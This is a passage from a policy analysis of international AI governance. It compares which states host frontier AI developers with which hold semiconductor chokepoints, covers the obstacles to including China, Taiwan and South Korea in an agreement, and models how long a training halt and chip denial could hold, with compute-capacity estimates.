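### South Korea: replaceable firms in a country that is hard to replace

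Buyers can switch quite quickly between South Korea's two big memory makers, SK Hynix and Samsung. SK Hynix's share of revenue from high-bandwidth memory (HBM) fell from 58 to 50 percent between the first and second quarters of 2026, while Samsung's rose from 21 to 33 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix’s HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026). Samsung may since have taken the lead. The investment bank Bernstein estimated Samsung's third-quarter HBM revenue at $8.7 billion and SK Hynix's at $7.6 billion (권, 2026, *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*). These estimates are rough because Bernstein worked from regional export statistics.

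Neither firm would pass the share test alone, but the same government has authority over both. Their combined share of the market rose from 79 percent in the first quarter to about 82 percent in the second, even though the leading firm's share fell. Micron, the only other large supplier, would have to produce more than five times as much as it does now to replace both.

Replacing them would probably take less time than replacing ASML. 凤凰网's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026) reports that the research firm Counterpoint expects the main new memory factories to start production in 2028. Micron might move faster by converting some of its ordinary DRAM lines to HBM. SK Hynix recently did the reverse, switching some capacity to ordinary DRAM when problems with its newest memory, HBM4, delayed approval by customers. Any newcomer could face similar problems, since even SK Hynix, the market leader, had trouble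 making a new generation of HBM that met its buyers' requirements.

China's best hope of a substitute is CXMT, whose share of worldwide DRAM revenue rose from 5 percent in the third quarter of 2025 to 9 percent a year later (박, 2026, *中 CXMT, 3분기 D램 점유율 9%…1년 만에 두 배 가까이 성장*). These figures cover all DRAM, not just HBM, and much of the company's revenue growth came from high prices. Counterpoint expects CXMT to lose market share as its competitors ship more HBM4.

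Memory could become replaceable sooner than advanced processors because making it depends less on EUV. Micron made HBM3E, the generation before HBM4, on a process that uses only DUV. A country without EUV machines might therefore be able to make fairly modern HBM, though it would still have to master the stacking. Accelerators can also use older generations of HBM, though they lose some speed. South Korea passes the share test today, but its position is weaker than Taiwan's because memory could be replaced sooner and with older equipment.

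### Japan: many important products

Some of the materials and tools behind Japan's claim are much easier to replace than others.

Wafers are the weakest part of the claim that Japan's chip inputs cannot be replaced. Shin-Etsu and Sumco make roughly half of the world's supply, so replacing them would require other producers, including established ones in Taiwan, Germany and South Korea, to roughly double their output. Building the new plants would take years, but these producers already know how to make wafers.

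Photoresist is a stronger case. ORF Middle East writes that the Japanese companies JSR, Shin-Etsu and Tokyo Ohka Kogyo together dominate the supply, and a chipmaker cannot switch advanced resists without adjusting its process and testing the results, because a small impurity can ruin a batch of wafers. A dispute in 2019 suggests that this dominance has limits. Japan tightened export controls on photoresist and two other chemicals sold to South Korea, but Korean chipmakers kept their factories running, partly by finding other sources, which reportedly included a Belgian plant linked to JSR. It was a mild test because Japan went on approving some shipments, but it showed that a Japanese company's products do not always have to come from Japan.

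Japan's best claims are in narrower markets:

- **Coating machines:** Tokyo Electron makes around nine in ten of the machines that spread photoresist on wafers and develop it after exposure.
- **Mask inspection:** Lasertec has been the only seller of machines that check EUV masks for defects using EUV light.
- **Insulating film:** Ajinomoto, better known for food seasoning, makes nearly all of the insulating film in the base layers of high-end processors.

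Each of these comes close to a monopoly, but buyers would have more ways to adapt to losing one of them than to losing ASML. For example, a factory could inspect masks by other methods and accept more defects. American and South Korean firms also have experience with related tools and materials that they could use to develop replacements.

A monopoly on one input is simpler to use. The Dutch government can affect every advanced chip factory in the world through decisions about one company's exports, whereas Japan would have to coordinate many companies in different industries. But one successful competitor could end a monopoly, while Japan's position would erode more slowly. Suppose, for illustration, that a rival has an 80 percent chance of replacing each of five Japanese products within a given period, and that these chances are independent. Its chance of replacing all five is then 0.8⁵,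 or about 33 percent.

Japan is therefore the least clear case when each input is judged separately, but it could do a lot of damage by withholding several at once. The Netherlands adds more to an agreement if members need one state that can block outsiders' chipmaking on its own. Members have a good reason to include Japan as well if they expect outsiders to spend years building their own supply chain.

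### The United States belongs on both lists

The United States is strong at more steps in chipmaking than any other country, though it has no equivalent of ASML. American firms design accelerators, make chip design software, and supply many of the machines for etching and deposition. One of them, KLA, leads in inspecting wafers for defects.

American companies also contribute to other countries' chokepoints. ORF Middle East notes that ASML's machines contain critical American components and intellectual property, which gives the US government influence over Dutch exports. Any plan to withhold high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would have to include the American company Micron.

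Design software is probably the American chip input that is hardest to replace. Chinese companies sell tools for some parts of the job, but designing the most advanced chips requires a complete set of programs that fit TSMC's process exactly, which the software companies develop with TSMC over several years. Older software still works on older processes, but becomes less useful with each new generation.

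Accelerator design is easier to replace. Huawei already designs accelerators that Chinese developers can use, and its main difficulty is getting enough of them made. Etching and deposition tools are also becoming easier to replace. James reports that Chinese makers of these tools now outsell KLA. KLA mainly sells inspection equipment, so this is better evidence of how fast the Chinese firms have grown than of how close they are to Applied Materials and Lam Research. China's output of lithography tools, by contrast, is tiny.

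None of these Chinese substitutes is good enough today to take a state off the chokepoint list. The larger change so far is TSMC's growth in Arizona, which gives the United States a share of advanced fabrication, the major step for which it had depended most on Taiwan.

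## Where the two lists part: China, Taiwan and South Korea

The table sets the eight states discussed so far against both criteria.

| State | Home to frontier developers? | Holds a chip chokepoint? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes, and its developers lead | Yes: design software, accelerator designs, chipmaking tools, some high-bandwidth memory (HBM) |
| China | Yes, about six months behind in September 2026 | No, though it is building substitutes |
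| United Kingdom | Only if Google DeepMind counts as British | No |
| France | Doubtful; Mistral was about 13 months behind | No |
| Taiwan | No | Yes: about 90% of the most advanced logic chips |
| Netherlands | No | Yes: every EUV machine |
| Japan | No | Yes, but the least clear case |
| South Korea | Not yet, though it had five notable models in 2025 | Yes: about 82% of HBM revenue |

Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, place the cutoff for frontier developers just below China. They use the definition of a frontier model in California's Senate Bill 53, which sets a threshold of 10²⁶ operations of training compute. They treat France and Canada as boundary cases because France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere train general-purpose models that fall below that threshold. Epoch AI's estimates suggest that applying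 the threshold strictly might exclude China too, so China's place on the developer list depends more on how its models perform than on what is known about their training compute.

### Measuring the overlap

Dividing the number of states on both lists by the number on at least one gives a simple measure of how far the lists agree. The chokepoint list has five members here because the United States counts as a chokepoint holder.

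If the developer list contains only the United States and China, there are six states across the two lists and one is on both, an overlap of 1/6, or about 17 percent. Adding the United Kingdom and France lowers the overlap to 1/8, because neither holds a chokepoint. South Korea is already on the chokepoint list, so adding it as a fifth developer state raises the overlap to 2/8 without changing the total of eight.

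The United States is the only state on both lists in the first two versions. Without it on the chokepoint list, the three results would be 0/6, 0/8 and 1/8. Removing Japan, the weakest chokepoint case, instead would change the results less, to 1/5, 1/7 and 2/7.

This measure weights all states equally, so it can't show that losing the United States would do far more damage than losing France. But it does show that an agreement between the two leading developer states needs two signatures, while one that also includes every chokepoint state needs six. The hardest to get are China's, Taiwan's and South Korea's, each for a different reason.

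### China as necessary member and target

An agreement on restraint needs China because Chinese developers could take the lead within months if American developers alone stopped. But under the chokepoint criterion as governments now use it, the members are trying to keep chips from China.

The criterion doesn't require this. Under Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement, for example, China could buy chips if its regulation were certified. Existing US controls apply to China whatever rules it sets for its own developers.

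The United States tightened those controls again on 16 November 2026. Citing a high risk of diversion to China, it now requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The rule also aims to stop Chinese companies from renting computing power in foreign data centres. The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026) reports that the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that such rentals would supply nearly a third of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027, and smuggled chips another 7 percent. If the forecast was right and the United States enforces the rule thoroughly, a large part of China's expected supply is at risk.

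China can also withhold inputs. It makes 99 percent of the world's primary low-purity gallium, and its export controls on minerals helped push Washington to back down in the 2025 trade war.

### Denial, trust and leverage

One argument against combining chip denial with an agreement on restraint is that denial destroys the trust such an agreement requires. If China limited its developers now, it would be doing so while behind, and it would have to trust the United States not to use the pause to extend its lead. Chip controls suggest that Washington wants China to stay behind no matter what Beijing promises. Controls could also make an agreement harder to verify, because a developer that relies on smuggled or secretly rented chips has a reason to hide how much compute it has.

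China's government has made a narrower complaint, that promises were broken. The day after the November rule, its foreign ministry said the restrictions went against common understandings between the two sides. If the government thinks the last understanding was broken, it will probably ask for more in return for the next one.

The opposing argument is that denying China chips gives it a reason to negotiate. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis, said that China needed to stop the "spiral of additional export controls" and should negotiate "night and day" with friendly parts of the Trump administration, according to China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026). On this view, Beijing might accept limits on its developers in exchange for chips or a promise of no further controls.

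That trade would work only if China wanted the chips and knew what it had to do to get them. China's demand is uncertain. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s, the most advanced Nvidia chips China can buy under licence, while they tried to build their own. Bessent had an interest in playing down the effect of American policy on sales, but Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026) also reported in September that licensed chips were not selling.

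It is even less clear which Chinese concession on AI, if any, would end the American chip controls. Chatham House describes American policy as inconsistent. President Trump scrapped his predecessor's main rule on chip exports in May 2025 and later relaxed controls on the H200 while putting a 25 percent tariff on it. Congress meanwhile pushed for tighter controls.

### What China has done in response

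China's record since 2024 includes retaliation, protest and cooperation, sometimes within the same month:

- **December 2024:** China banned exports of several critical minerals to the United States in retaliation for wider chip controls. It suspended the ban in November 2025 as part of a trade truce.
- **May 2026:** Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing but signed nothing on it.
- **June 2026:** The United States moved to close what it called loopholes in its chip rules. China's commerce ministry urged it to "correct its erroneous practices" but threatened no specific response, according to Global Times' *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (2026).
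- **September 2026:** The two countries agreed to set up the AI incident channel while the chip controls stayed in force.
- **October 2026:** China proposed adding 40 technologies to its own list of banned or restricted exports, 23 of them in AI, according to Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026).
- **November 2026:** The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures against the new chip rule and asked for consultation in the same statement, which appears in Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Two days later Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, where, according to Bessent, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. On 24 November China extended its suspension of the minerals ban to 27 January 2027, as Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export*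 (2026) reports.

China accepted the incident channel in September and the military AI commitment in November, the second within days of the new controls, so denial did not make cooperation impossible. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University told The Straits Times that Beijing was keeping the dispute over chips separate from the trade truce but could still escalate if Washington went further.

But neither commitment required much trust. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the two sides had not made clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each would tell the other. The military commitment doesn't limit what either country's developers can train. A cap on training runs would be far harder to accept, and harder to check, so distrust could still prevent one.

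The evidence for leverage is just as limited. China kept talking under pressure, but it gave up nothing significant on AI development, and the United States doesn't appear to have offered to lift its controls in return for restraint. China's patience also has other possible explanations. Xi has a leadership congress in 2027 and an interest in stable relations until then, and the wider trade truce, which also covers tariffs, runs until 10 January 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

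China may not be the more reluctant party. At the September summit, Xi called for AI safeguards while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Xi gives up little by taking this position while China is behind, because general limits would bind American developers first. Still, his call for safeguards makes the lack of a stronger agreement poor evidence that chip controls have driven China away.

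China's October proposal is the most worrying sign for an agreement that depends on both countries. It would ban exports of 14 technologies and require licences for the other 26. The list also covers solar power and biomedicine, so it is more than a reply to chip controls. The proposal is still a draft, but if China adopts it, each country will be withholding AI technology from the other, and negotiators will have two sets of controls to unwind.

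### A simulation of the 2022 chip controls

Le, Bui and colleagues (2026) used language models to explore whether the parties to this dispute would cooperate. *GPS-BENCH* is a benchmark for simulating how governments, companies and other groups respond to a policy. One case study covers the controls of October 2022, when the United States barred exports to China of advanced AI chips and the tools to make them.

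The simulation used 13 agents, each a language model playing one party. The parties included the American and Chinese governments, chipmakers and AI developers from both countries, Taiwan, TSMC, the EU, India, and the Dutch, Japanese and Korean toolmakers. Each agent received a record of its party's past behaviour, goals and red lines. The agents ran on two models, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-72B.

The agents first spent ten rounds trying to persuade one another, but almost none changed position. Agents running on DeepSeek-V3 changed position in one of 370 opportunities, and those running on Qwen2.5-72B did so in 13 of 390. Commercial interests mattered more than nationality at this stage. Chipmakers and AI developers on both sides wanted looser limits, as did TSMC and the toolmakers.

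In a second exercise, each agent chose an action to take alone and then proposed joint actions to specific partners, who could accept, reject or make a counter-offer. The agents formed 77 coalitions over six rounds, and none included members from both the American and Chinese sides. The American side, which Taiwan, TSMC and the toolmakers all joined, planned a secure supply chain, including an Arizona chip factory closed to China and an American–Taiwanese packaging line. The Chinese side planned for self-reliance, including a $50 billion national chip fund.

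Le and colleagues then changed the instructions to require each agent to include a rival. This time, 37 of 72 coalitions included rivals. The deals included a category of less powerful chips that both sides could verify and trade, a joint research fund for older chip technology, and an exchange of compute for safety commitments. None of them offered the most advanced chips for trade.

Le and colleagues attribute the contrast to the instruction, and warn against concluding from it that the United States and China could cooperate if someone pushed them to. An agent told to find a partner among its rivals will often find one, but the real governments have nobody to give them that order.

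The 77 coalitions also aren't independent pieces of evidence, because they all came from the same cast of agents, run on models probably trained on many accounts of US–China rivalry. Both models' training data ran to about 2024, so it could have included the parties' responses to the 2022 controls. The public record that shaped the agents contains little about private negotiations, where governments might make offers they would deny in public.

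Dividing the work among separate agents also made the benchmark's predictions less accurate. Le and colleagues tested how well different methods predicted whether a policy would help or harm each party. A single model call given all the parties at once scored 0.77 out of 1, while separate agents scored 0.65, rising to 0.70 after three rounds of messages between them. In another case, on a US research programme, the simulation correctly matched Nvidia and Microsoft as contributors but presented their separate commitments as a deal between them.

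A simulation like this can suggest terms that negotiators might have missed, such as the verified category of weaker chips. It can also expose conflicts of interest within a country. Taiwan's agent, for example, favored keeping the controls, while TSMC's favored relaxing them. The simulation can't estimate how likely a real agreement is, or show that the chokepoint states would side with Washington if joining meant losing their Chinese customers.

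### Why Taiwan can rarely sign

An agreement to withhold advanced chips would need Taiwan more than almost any other state, but most treaties are open only to states whose governments the other parties recognise. The United Nations gave China's seat to the government in Beijing in 1971, and only about a dozen states now have full diplomatic relations with Taiwan. The UN Secretary-General, who holds the official copies of many treaties, would not accept Taiwan's signature even on a treaty open to "all states".

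Beijing considers Taiwan part of China and claims the sole right to represent it abroad. It would object to any seat that gave Taiwan the same status as the other members. A chip agreement would strengthen the objection by giving Taipei a formal say over what China can buy. *The Netherlands joins US-led push to secure AI and chip supply chains* (van Gerven, 2025) suggests that China's claims are also why Taiwan isn't an official member of Pax Silica.

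Taiwan's government sees meetings like the Pax Silica summit as a chance to raise its standing. After a deputy minister attended the summit in June 2026, Taiwan's foreign ministry said supply-chain cooperation would help expand the island's "international space", according to CNA's *台灣出席矽盛世峰會* (2026). That gives Beijing a reason to treat even a technical role for Taiwan in an AI agreement as a political one.

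China's membership therefore makes it harder for Taiwan to join. China could refuse to join unless the other members exclude Taiwan. If China stays out, they could admit Taiwan, but each would risk Chinese retaliation.

### Ways to include Taiwan

Taiwan joined the World Trade Organization in January 2002, three weeks after China, as the "Separate Customs Territory of Taiwan, Penghu, Kinmen and Matsu". Any customs territory with full control over its foreign trade can join the WTO, even if it isn't a recognised state. Taiwan has the same kind of binding obligations as other members, and in 2009 it also joined an agreement on government procurement that covers only some WTO members.

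An AI agreement could borrow this formula and open membership to "states and separate customs territories". It could then bind Taiwan's government on export licences, the commitment most needed for withholding chips. Training limits and data-centre inspections would fit less easily because they go beyond trade. The WTO itself would be a poor venue, since it usually decides by consensus and China could block the agreement. WTO rules also generally forbid export bans, so members withholding chips would have to rely on the national security exception.

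Taiwan has belonged to the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) since 1991 under the name "Chinese Taipei". APEC calls its members "economies", which avoids the question of statehood. An AI agreement could use the same term to bring Taiwan into talks on testing methods or the reporting of chip sales. But APEC's commitments are voluntary, and an agreement on the same terms would not oblige Taiwan to refuse a sale.

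Fisheries offer a stronger precedent. Taiwan takes part as a "fishing entity" in the commission that manages tuna stocks in the western and central Pacific, and it agreed in a separate document to follow the commission's binding rules. China is a member, so it has accepted a binding arrangement that includes Taiwan, though the subject was narrow and Taiwan's title did not imply statehood. Beijing would probably be less flexible about advanced chips, which matter far more to its security and economy.

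Countries that don't recognise Taiwan deal with it through representative offices that do much of the work of embassies. The American Institute in Taiwan and its Taiwanese counterpart in Washington signed a trade agreement in 2023, which Congress approved by law. Japan and Taiwan used similar bodies for a fishing agreement in 2013.

This route can produce large commitments. Under a US–Taiwan trade agreement from January 2026, Taiwanese companies committed to invest $250 billion in American chip and AI industries, and Taiwan's government agreed to provide another $250 billion in credit, according to the Stimson Center. The same month, Taiwan endorsed the principles of Pax Silica in a joint statement with the United States. An agreement on chips could work similarly, with Taiwan promising Washington to apply the same export rules as the members.

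These arrangements bind Taiwan only as far as it writes them into its own laws and licensing rules. They are also bilateral, so the United States, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would each need a separate agreement with Taiwan and would have to keep the terms of all four consistent as the technology changed. Taiwan would have no vote on changes to the terms unless the members gave it one informally.

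TSMC could promise to refuse orders from unapproved customers, report how many AI chips it makes, or let auditors into its factories. Governments could enforce these promises through contracts or export licence conditions. This avoids the question of Taiwan's statehood, because companies often make commitments to foreign governments.

A company can't supply everything that a government can, though. TSMC can't prosecute smugglers or control other Taiwanese companies, such as the packaging firm ASE. A change in Taiwanese law could also override its promises. And its interests differ from the Taiwanese government's, much as the simulation suggested. TSMC earns money by selling more chips, while the government also wants foreign countries to depend on Taiwan enough to help defend it.

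Agreements through representative offices look like the most practical choice if China is a member, because they can bind Taiwan's government without giving it a seat. If China is not a member, membership as a customs territory would be better, since it would give Taiwan the same obligations as everyone else and a say in changing them. Commitments by TSMC would be useful in both cases, mainly for information and audits that Taiwan's government would otherwise have to obtain itself.

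### South Korea as seller, buyer and developer

South Korea can sign treaties, but it would come to the talks with conflicting interests. It is the only one of the four chokepoint states with a serious claim to a place on the developer list, because it has active developers and a national model programme.

South Korea sells memory, so it would lose customers if members withheld HBM from outsiders. The loss might be small while memory is scarce, because other buyers could take the output, but it would grow once new factories opened. Samsung and SK Hynix also have large memory factories in China, which Beijing could easily target in retaliation. The Netherlands and Japan also sell to China, but neither has as much memory production there to lose.

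South Korea makes memory for AI accelerators, but its developers have to buy the finished chips from abroad because the country can't make them itself. In October 2025 Nvidia announced plans to supply more than 260,000 accelerators to South Korea's government and companies. Seoul would therefore want a guarantee that members could keep buying chips, especially if it gave up memory sales to enforce the agreement.

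As a developer, South Korea would care most about where the agreement set its limit on training. The limit of 10²⁴ FLOP proposed by Scher and colleagues would probably stop South Korea's national programme from reaching its target, since DeepSeek-R1 already exceeded that limit in January 2025. A limit of 10²⁶ FLOP would give Korean teams much more room, and they could gain ground because the leaders would have to stop while they caught up.

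But a limit that held back the leaders could hurt South Korea's memory makers, Samsung and SK Hynix, even if it helped the country's AI developers. The accelerators used for training contain HBM, so smaller training runs would reduce demand for it unless sales of chips that run finished models made up the difference.

Seoul would probably prefer a high limit on training, narrow restrictions on exports and guaranteed access to accelerators. The United States and China might resist a high training limit, since one that let South Korea catch up would let other countries catch up too. In return, South Korea could offer its control over memory, which gives it a stronger bargaining position than France or the United Kingdom. That position will weaken if Micron or China's CXMT can replace Korean HBM before South Korea has a frontier developer of its own.

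## What each group of states can enforce

Home states can act on chips that are already running, while chokepoint states mainly affect future purchases. Two simple models show how many members each kind of agreement needs and which member's absence would make it fail.

### Restraint depends on the strongest outsider

The economist Jack Hirshleifer illustrated the underlying problem in 1983 with a low-lying island where each landowner builds the sea wall on his own land. The sea comes in over the lowest stretch, so the least careful owner sets the level of protection for everyone. Economists call protection of this kind a "weakest-link" good. Scott Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?* (2007) applies the idea to relations between states, with smallpox as a leading example. Eradication required every country to stop the disease, and the last natural case was in Somalia in 1977.

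Restraint in AI is similar, except that the weak link is the most capable developer that has not stopped. A state with no serious developer can stay out without doing much harm. Let *L* be the number of months by which a state's best developer trails the world leader. If the members halt and everyone else carries on at the same pace, the time that the agreement buys is:

*T* = the smallest *L* among the states outside the agreement

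After *T* months, an outsider reaches the level where the members stopped. The table applies this rule to the estimates by Scher and colleagues, who put China about six months behind the United States and the next developer a couple of years behind.

| States that halt | Strongest developer left outside | Time bought |
|---|---|---|
| The four chokepoint states | American | None |
| China alone | American | None |
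| The United States alone | Chinese | About 6 months |
| Every state except China | Chinese | About 6 months |
| The United States and China | The next closest, wherever it is | Perhaps 2 years |

China adds about 18 months of delay if it joins the United States in a halt, but none if it halts alone. Britain, France and South Korea add no delay to an American halt unless China also joins.

More recent data support the first estimate better than the second. By Epoch AI's scores, China was still about six months behind in September 2026, but France's Mistral was only about 13 months behind in April. If Mistral is the closest developer outside the two leading states, a US–China halt might gain closer to one year than two.

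The model also relies on the doubtful assumption that outsiders keep their old pace. They might slow down without newer American or Chinese models to imitate, or speed up by hiring researchers left idle by the halt. Scher and colleagues point out that nobody knows how far the current frontier is from superintelligence, so even an accurate figure for *T* would not show whether the pause was long enough.

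AI differs from the sea wall in a more basic way, because no islander gains from leaving a gap. His own land floods too, so he will build if he trusts the others to. Governments are in that position only if they believe that superintelligence would be a disaster for whoever built it. Scher and colleagues believe this, but they accept that neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough in mid-2025 to halt. A government that expects the winner to gain power has a reason to carry on while others stop, and trust doesn't remove that reason. Promises to stop under these conditions, which Barrett treats separately as "mutual restraint", need penalties as well as reassurance.

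Restraint is also quick to undo, because a halt leaves members' chips in place and a government that withdraws can resume large training runs almost at once. Scher and colleagues considered dismantling the chips and the factories that make them, after which a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They rejected this because it would also end the safe use of existing models. Their plan instead relies on inspection to catch violators, then sanctions and, if those fail, more forceful ways to disrupt a project.

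### Denial has to close every production route

A chip factory with wafers and photoresist but no lithography machines makes no chips. Each input is necessary, so one supplier can close a production route by refusing to sell. But a buyer may have more than one route. If route *r* can produce *Q* chips a year, and each of its suppliers counts as 1 when it sells and 0 when it refuses, then:

total supply = the sum, over all routes, of *Q* × (supplier 1 × supplier 2 × …)

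A single effective denial can close a route, but denial succeeds overall only if every route is closed. In Hirshleifer's terms, denial is "best-shot" within a route because the largest single contribution decides the outcome, as when several people shoot at an incoming missile and one hit is enough. It is "weakest-link" across routes because the least protected route decides whether denial succeeds.

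When one state's refusal to sell is enough, each supplier state would rather another refuse and lose the sales. According to Techzine's *New U.S. law aims to halt ASML sales to China*, China provided 33 percent of ASML's revenue in 2025, so the Netherlands has a lot to lose by refusing first.

#### The TSMC route

TSMC makes almost all leading AI chips, and several states could stop the supply. Taiwan could order TSMC to refuse a customer, and deliveries would end within months, once the wafers already in production were finished. The United States could withhold design software, though this would hurt new designs more than chips already in production. The Netherlands could refuse to sell EUV machines, but at first this would only prevent TSMC from expanding. To reduce current output, it would also have to withhold parts and engineers. South Korea could withhold memory, but it would need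 American help, because the US company Micron could otherwise keep supplying some.

Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* notes that American rules already prohibit Chinese firms from using overseas factories to make advanced chips. But Epoch AI cites a teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading AI chip in 2025, that found processors made by TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Huawei had stockpiled and smuggled large amounts of both.

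Finished chips are also smuggled. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents (plausible range 290,000 to 1.6 million) into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's computing power. A supplier's refusal therefore usually enters the formula as a fraction rather than a zero, and the size of that fraction depends on how well governments police the supplier's customers and those customers' own customers.

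#### The Chinese domestic route

In China, SMIC makes 7-nanometre chips on lithography machines that ASML has already delivered. An export ban can't remove those machines, but it can make them harder to run. TrendForce's *USMCA Enters Annual Review* explains that lithography, etching and deposition tools need regular calibration, new consumables, software updates, repairs and visits from engineers. Without the manufacturer's help, a factory would probably have more downtime and more faulty chips.

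American legislators have tried to use this dependence. The *MATCH Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would have US officials press allied governments to require, and then refuse, licences for all relevant exports to listed Chinese facilities and for servicing equipment there. Existing controls are looser, though CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* describes significant and often discreet Dutch and Japanese steps to limit sales and servicing at advanced Chinese factories. Van Gerven (2026), in *US bill targets ASML’s immersion business in China with expanded export curbs*, reported that ASML needs a licence only to ship its more advanced immersion machines to certain Chinese companies.

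A full servicing ban would more likely weaken China's advanced chipmaking over several years than stop it. Bits&Chips' *ASML faces more restrictions in China*, written during an earlier round of pressure on The Hague, notes that US toolmakers already could not service their most advanced equipment in China. SMIC has still gone on making 7-nanometre chips. That is weak evidence about ASML, whose machines are more complex and have fewer substitutes. TrendForce expects Chinese factories to stockpile spare parts and hire outside repairers, but doubts that these repairers could fully replace the original suppliers' precision components and proprietary software.

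The ban would also need at least two states. Nikon of Japan is the only other major maker of immersion machines, as Techzine notes, so Chinese factories could turn to it for replacements if the Netherlands acted alone. Neither government is certain to take part. The Dutch government opposes the American bill, according to IO+'s *Government clashes with U.S. over strict ASML export rules* (2026). TrendForce's *U.S. May Push Near-Total ASML China Ban on DUV Sales and Servicing* (2026) cited a Dutch report in August that Washington was preparing to press for much stricter limits anyway.

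#### Memory as a second lever

Servicing is not the only weak point in China's domestic route. Epoch AI finds that high-bandwidth memory (HBM) limits Huawei's production more than anything else, and expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026. The estimate breaks down by the source of their memory:

| Source of memory | Huawei chips in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Lower-bandwidth memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
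| Stockpiled Samsung HBM, and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Other smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

About a third of the total therefore depends on foreign HBM. South Korea and the United States could reduce that amount by policing their exports more strictly, and the stockpile should run out this year in any case. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei used only Chinese HBM, its output would stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

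This leverage will weaken as Chinese production grows. Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2026, but Epoch AI expects the ratio to fall to 11 by 2028. By then, Huawei's weak processors will start to limit it more than the shortage of memory, making lithography the main constraint again.

The first row of the table also shows a flaw in the model, because a company can make a usable chip without an input that a good chip needs. Huawei could not get enough HBM, so it designed a chip without it. That chip has only half the memory bandwidth of its predecessor, and Huawei aims it at the stage of inference that needs the least bandwidth.

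#### What a small route can still do

Epoch AI puts Huawei's expected 2026 output at 880,000 H100-equivalents and Nvidia's at 23 million. If those were the only two companies, blocking supply from TSMC but not from Chinese manufacturers would remove about 96 percent of new computing power.

The remaining 4 percent is still a lot. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ eight-bit operations a second at its peak. If a training run achieves half of that, a tenth of Huawei's output for the year, or 88,000 H100-equivalents, would complete a run at Belfield's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 13 days. The run would actually take longer, because Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's and many of its chips are poorly suited to training. Even at a quarter of that efficiency, it would take less than two months.

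Denying chips to an outsider is therefore better at keeping it behind than at keeping it below a fixed limit. In a race, the ratio between the two sides' chips matters most, and 25 to 1 is a severe handicap. But a treaty that prohibits training above some number of operations depends on the absolute amount of compute, and even a small remaining supply of chips can be enough to exceed the limit.

Chokepoint states can still make restraint last longer. In the first model, *T* is the time an outsider takes to catch up, and an outsider with fewer chips takes longer. If the next developer would need two years to catch up during a US–China halt, a chip cut-off that halved its pace would raise *T* to four years.

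### Chips already installed and chips not yet made

Stanford HAI put the world's AI computing capacity at 17.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, when it was growing by a factor of 3.3 a year. At that rate, capacity would reach about 56 million a year later. A total halt in chip production at the start of that year would prevent about 39 million of those, or 70 percent, but would leave the existing 17.1 million in place. In general, if capacity grows by a factor of *g* each year, a one-year halt prevents a fraction 1 − 1/*g* of the capacity that would otherwise exist.

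Both inputs need updating. Stanford HAI's total rises by 3.9 million in the third quarter of 2025 but by only 0.5 million in the fourth, which suggests that the fourth-quarter data were incomplete. If the fourth-quarter increase had matched the third, the total would be 20.4 million. The stock began the year at 6.9 million, so that total would fit Epoch AI's estimate that the stock tripled during 2025.

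Growth has slowed since then. Li finds in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. Multiplying Stanford HAI's mid-2025 figure of 12.6 million by 2.6 gives about 33 million for mid-2026.

| Starting point | Installed at the start | Growth in a year | Expected a year later | Removed by a total halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025, Stanford HAI's figures | 17.1 million | 3.3× | 56 million | 39 million (70%) |
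| End of 2025, corrected total and slower growth | 20.4 million | 2.6× | 53 million | 33 million (62%) |
| Mid-2026, slower growth | 33 million | 2.6× | 85 million | 53 million (62%) |

Another method gives nearly the same answer. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* measures the chips sold each quarter, which have grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. Projecting those sales forward from mid-2026 puts the share removed at 61 percent.

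These figures are rough. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* covers only five chip designers and has to infer most sales from company accounts and press reports. Its uncertainty ranges typically span a factor of two. It uses each chip's specified performance and counts chips when they are delivered, so some would come online weeks or months after a halt. The calculation also assumes that every factory, including SMIC's, stops on the same day and that growth would otherwise have continued.

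The estimates don't account for chips wearing out, but this makes little difference over one year. AI hardware generally lasts several years, and about three fifths of the mid-2026 stock was less than a year old. An agreement that relied on existing chips wearing out would therefore take a long time to reduce the stock.

A halt in chip supplies also takes effect slowly. If capacity would otherwise have kept growing by a factor of 2.6 a year, a halt removes nothing on the first day, 62 percent of expected capacity after one year and 85 percent after two. It would do little to stop a training run planned for next spring, but it could remove most of the hardware for one planned for 2029. An order from a home state to stop training can apply to all 33 million H100-equivalents at once, if the government can enforce it.

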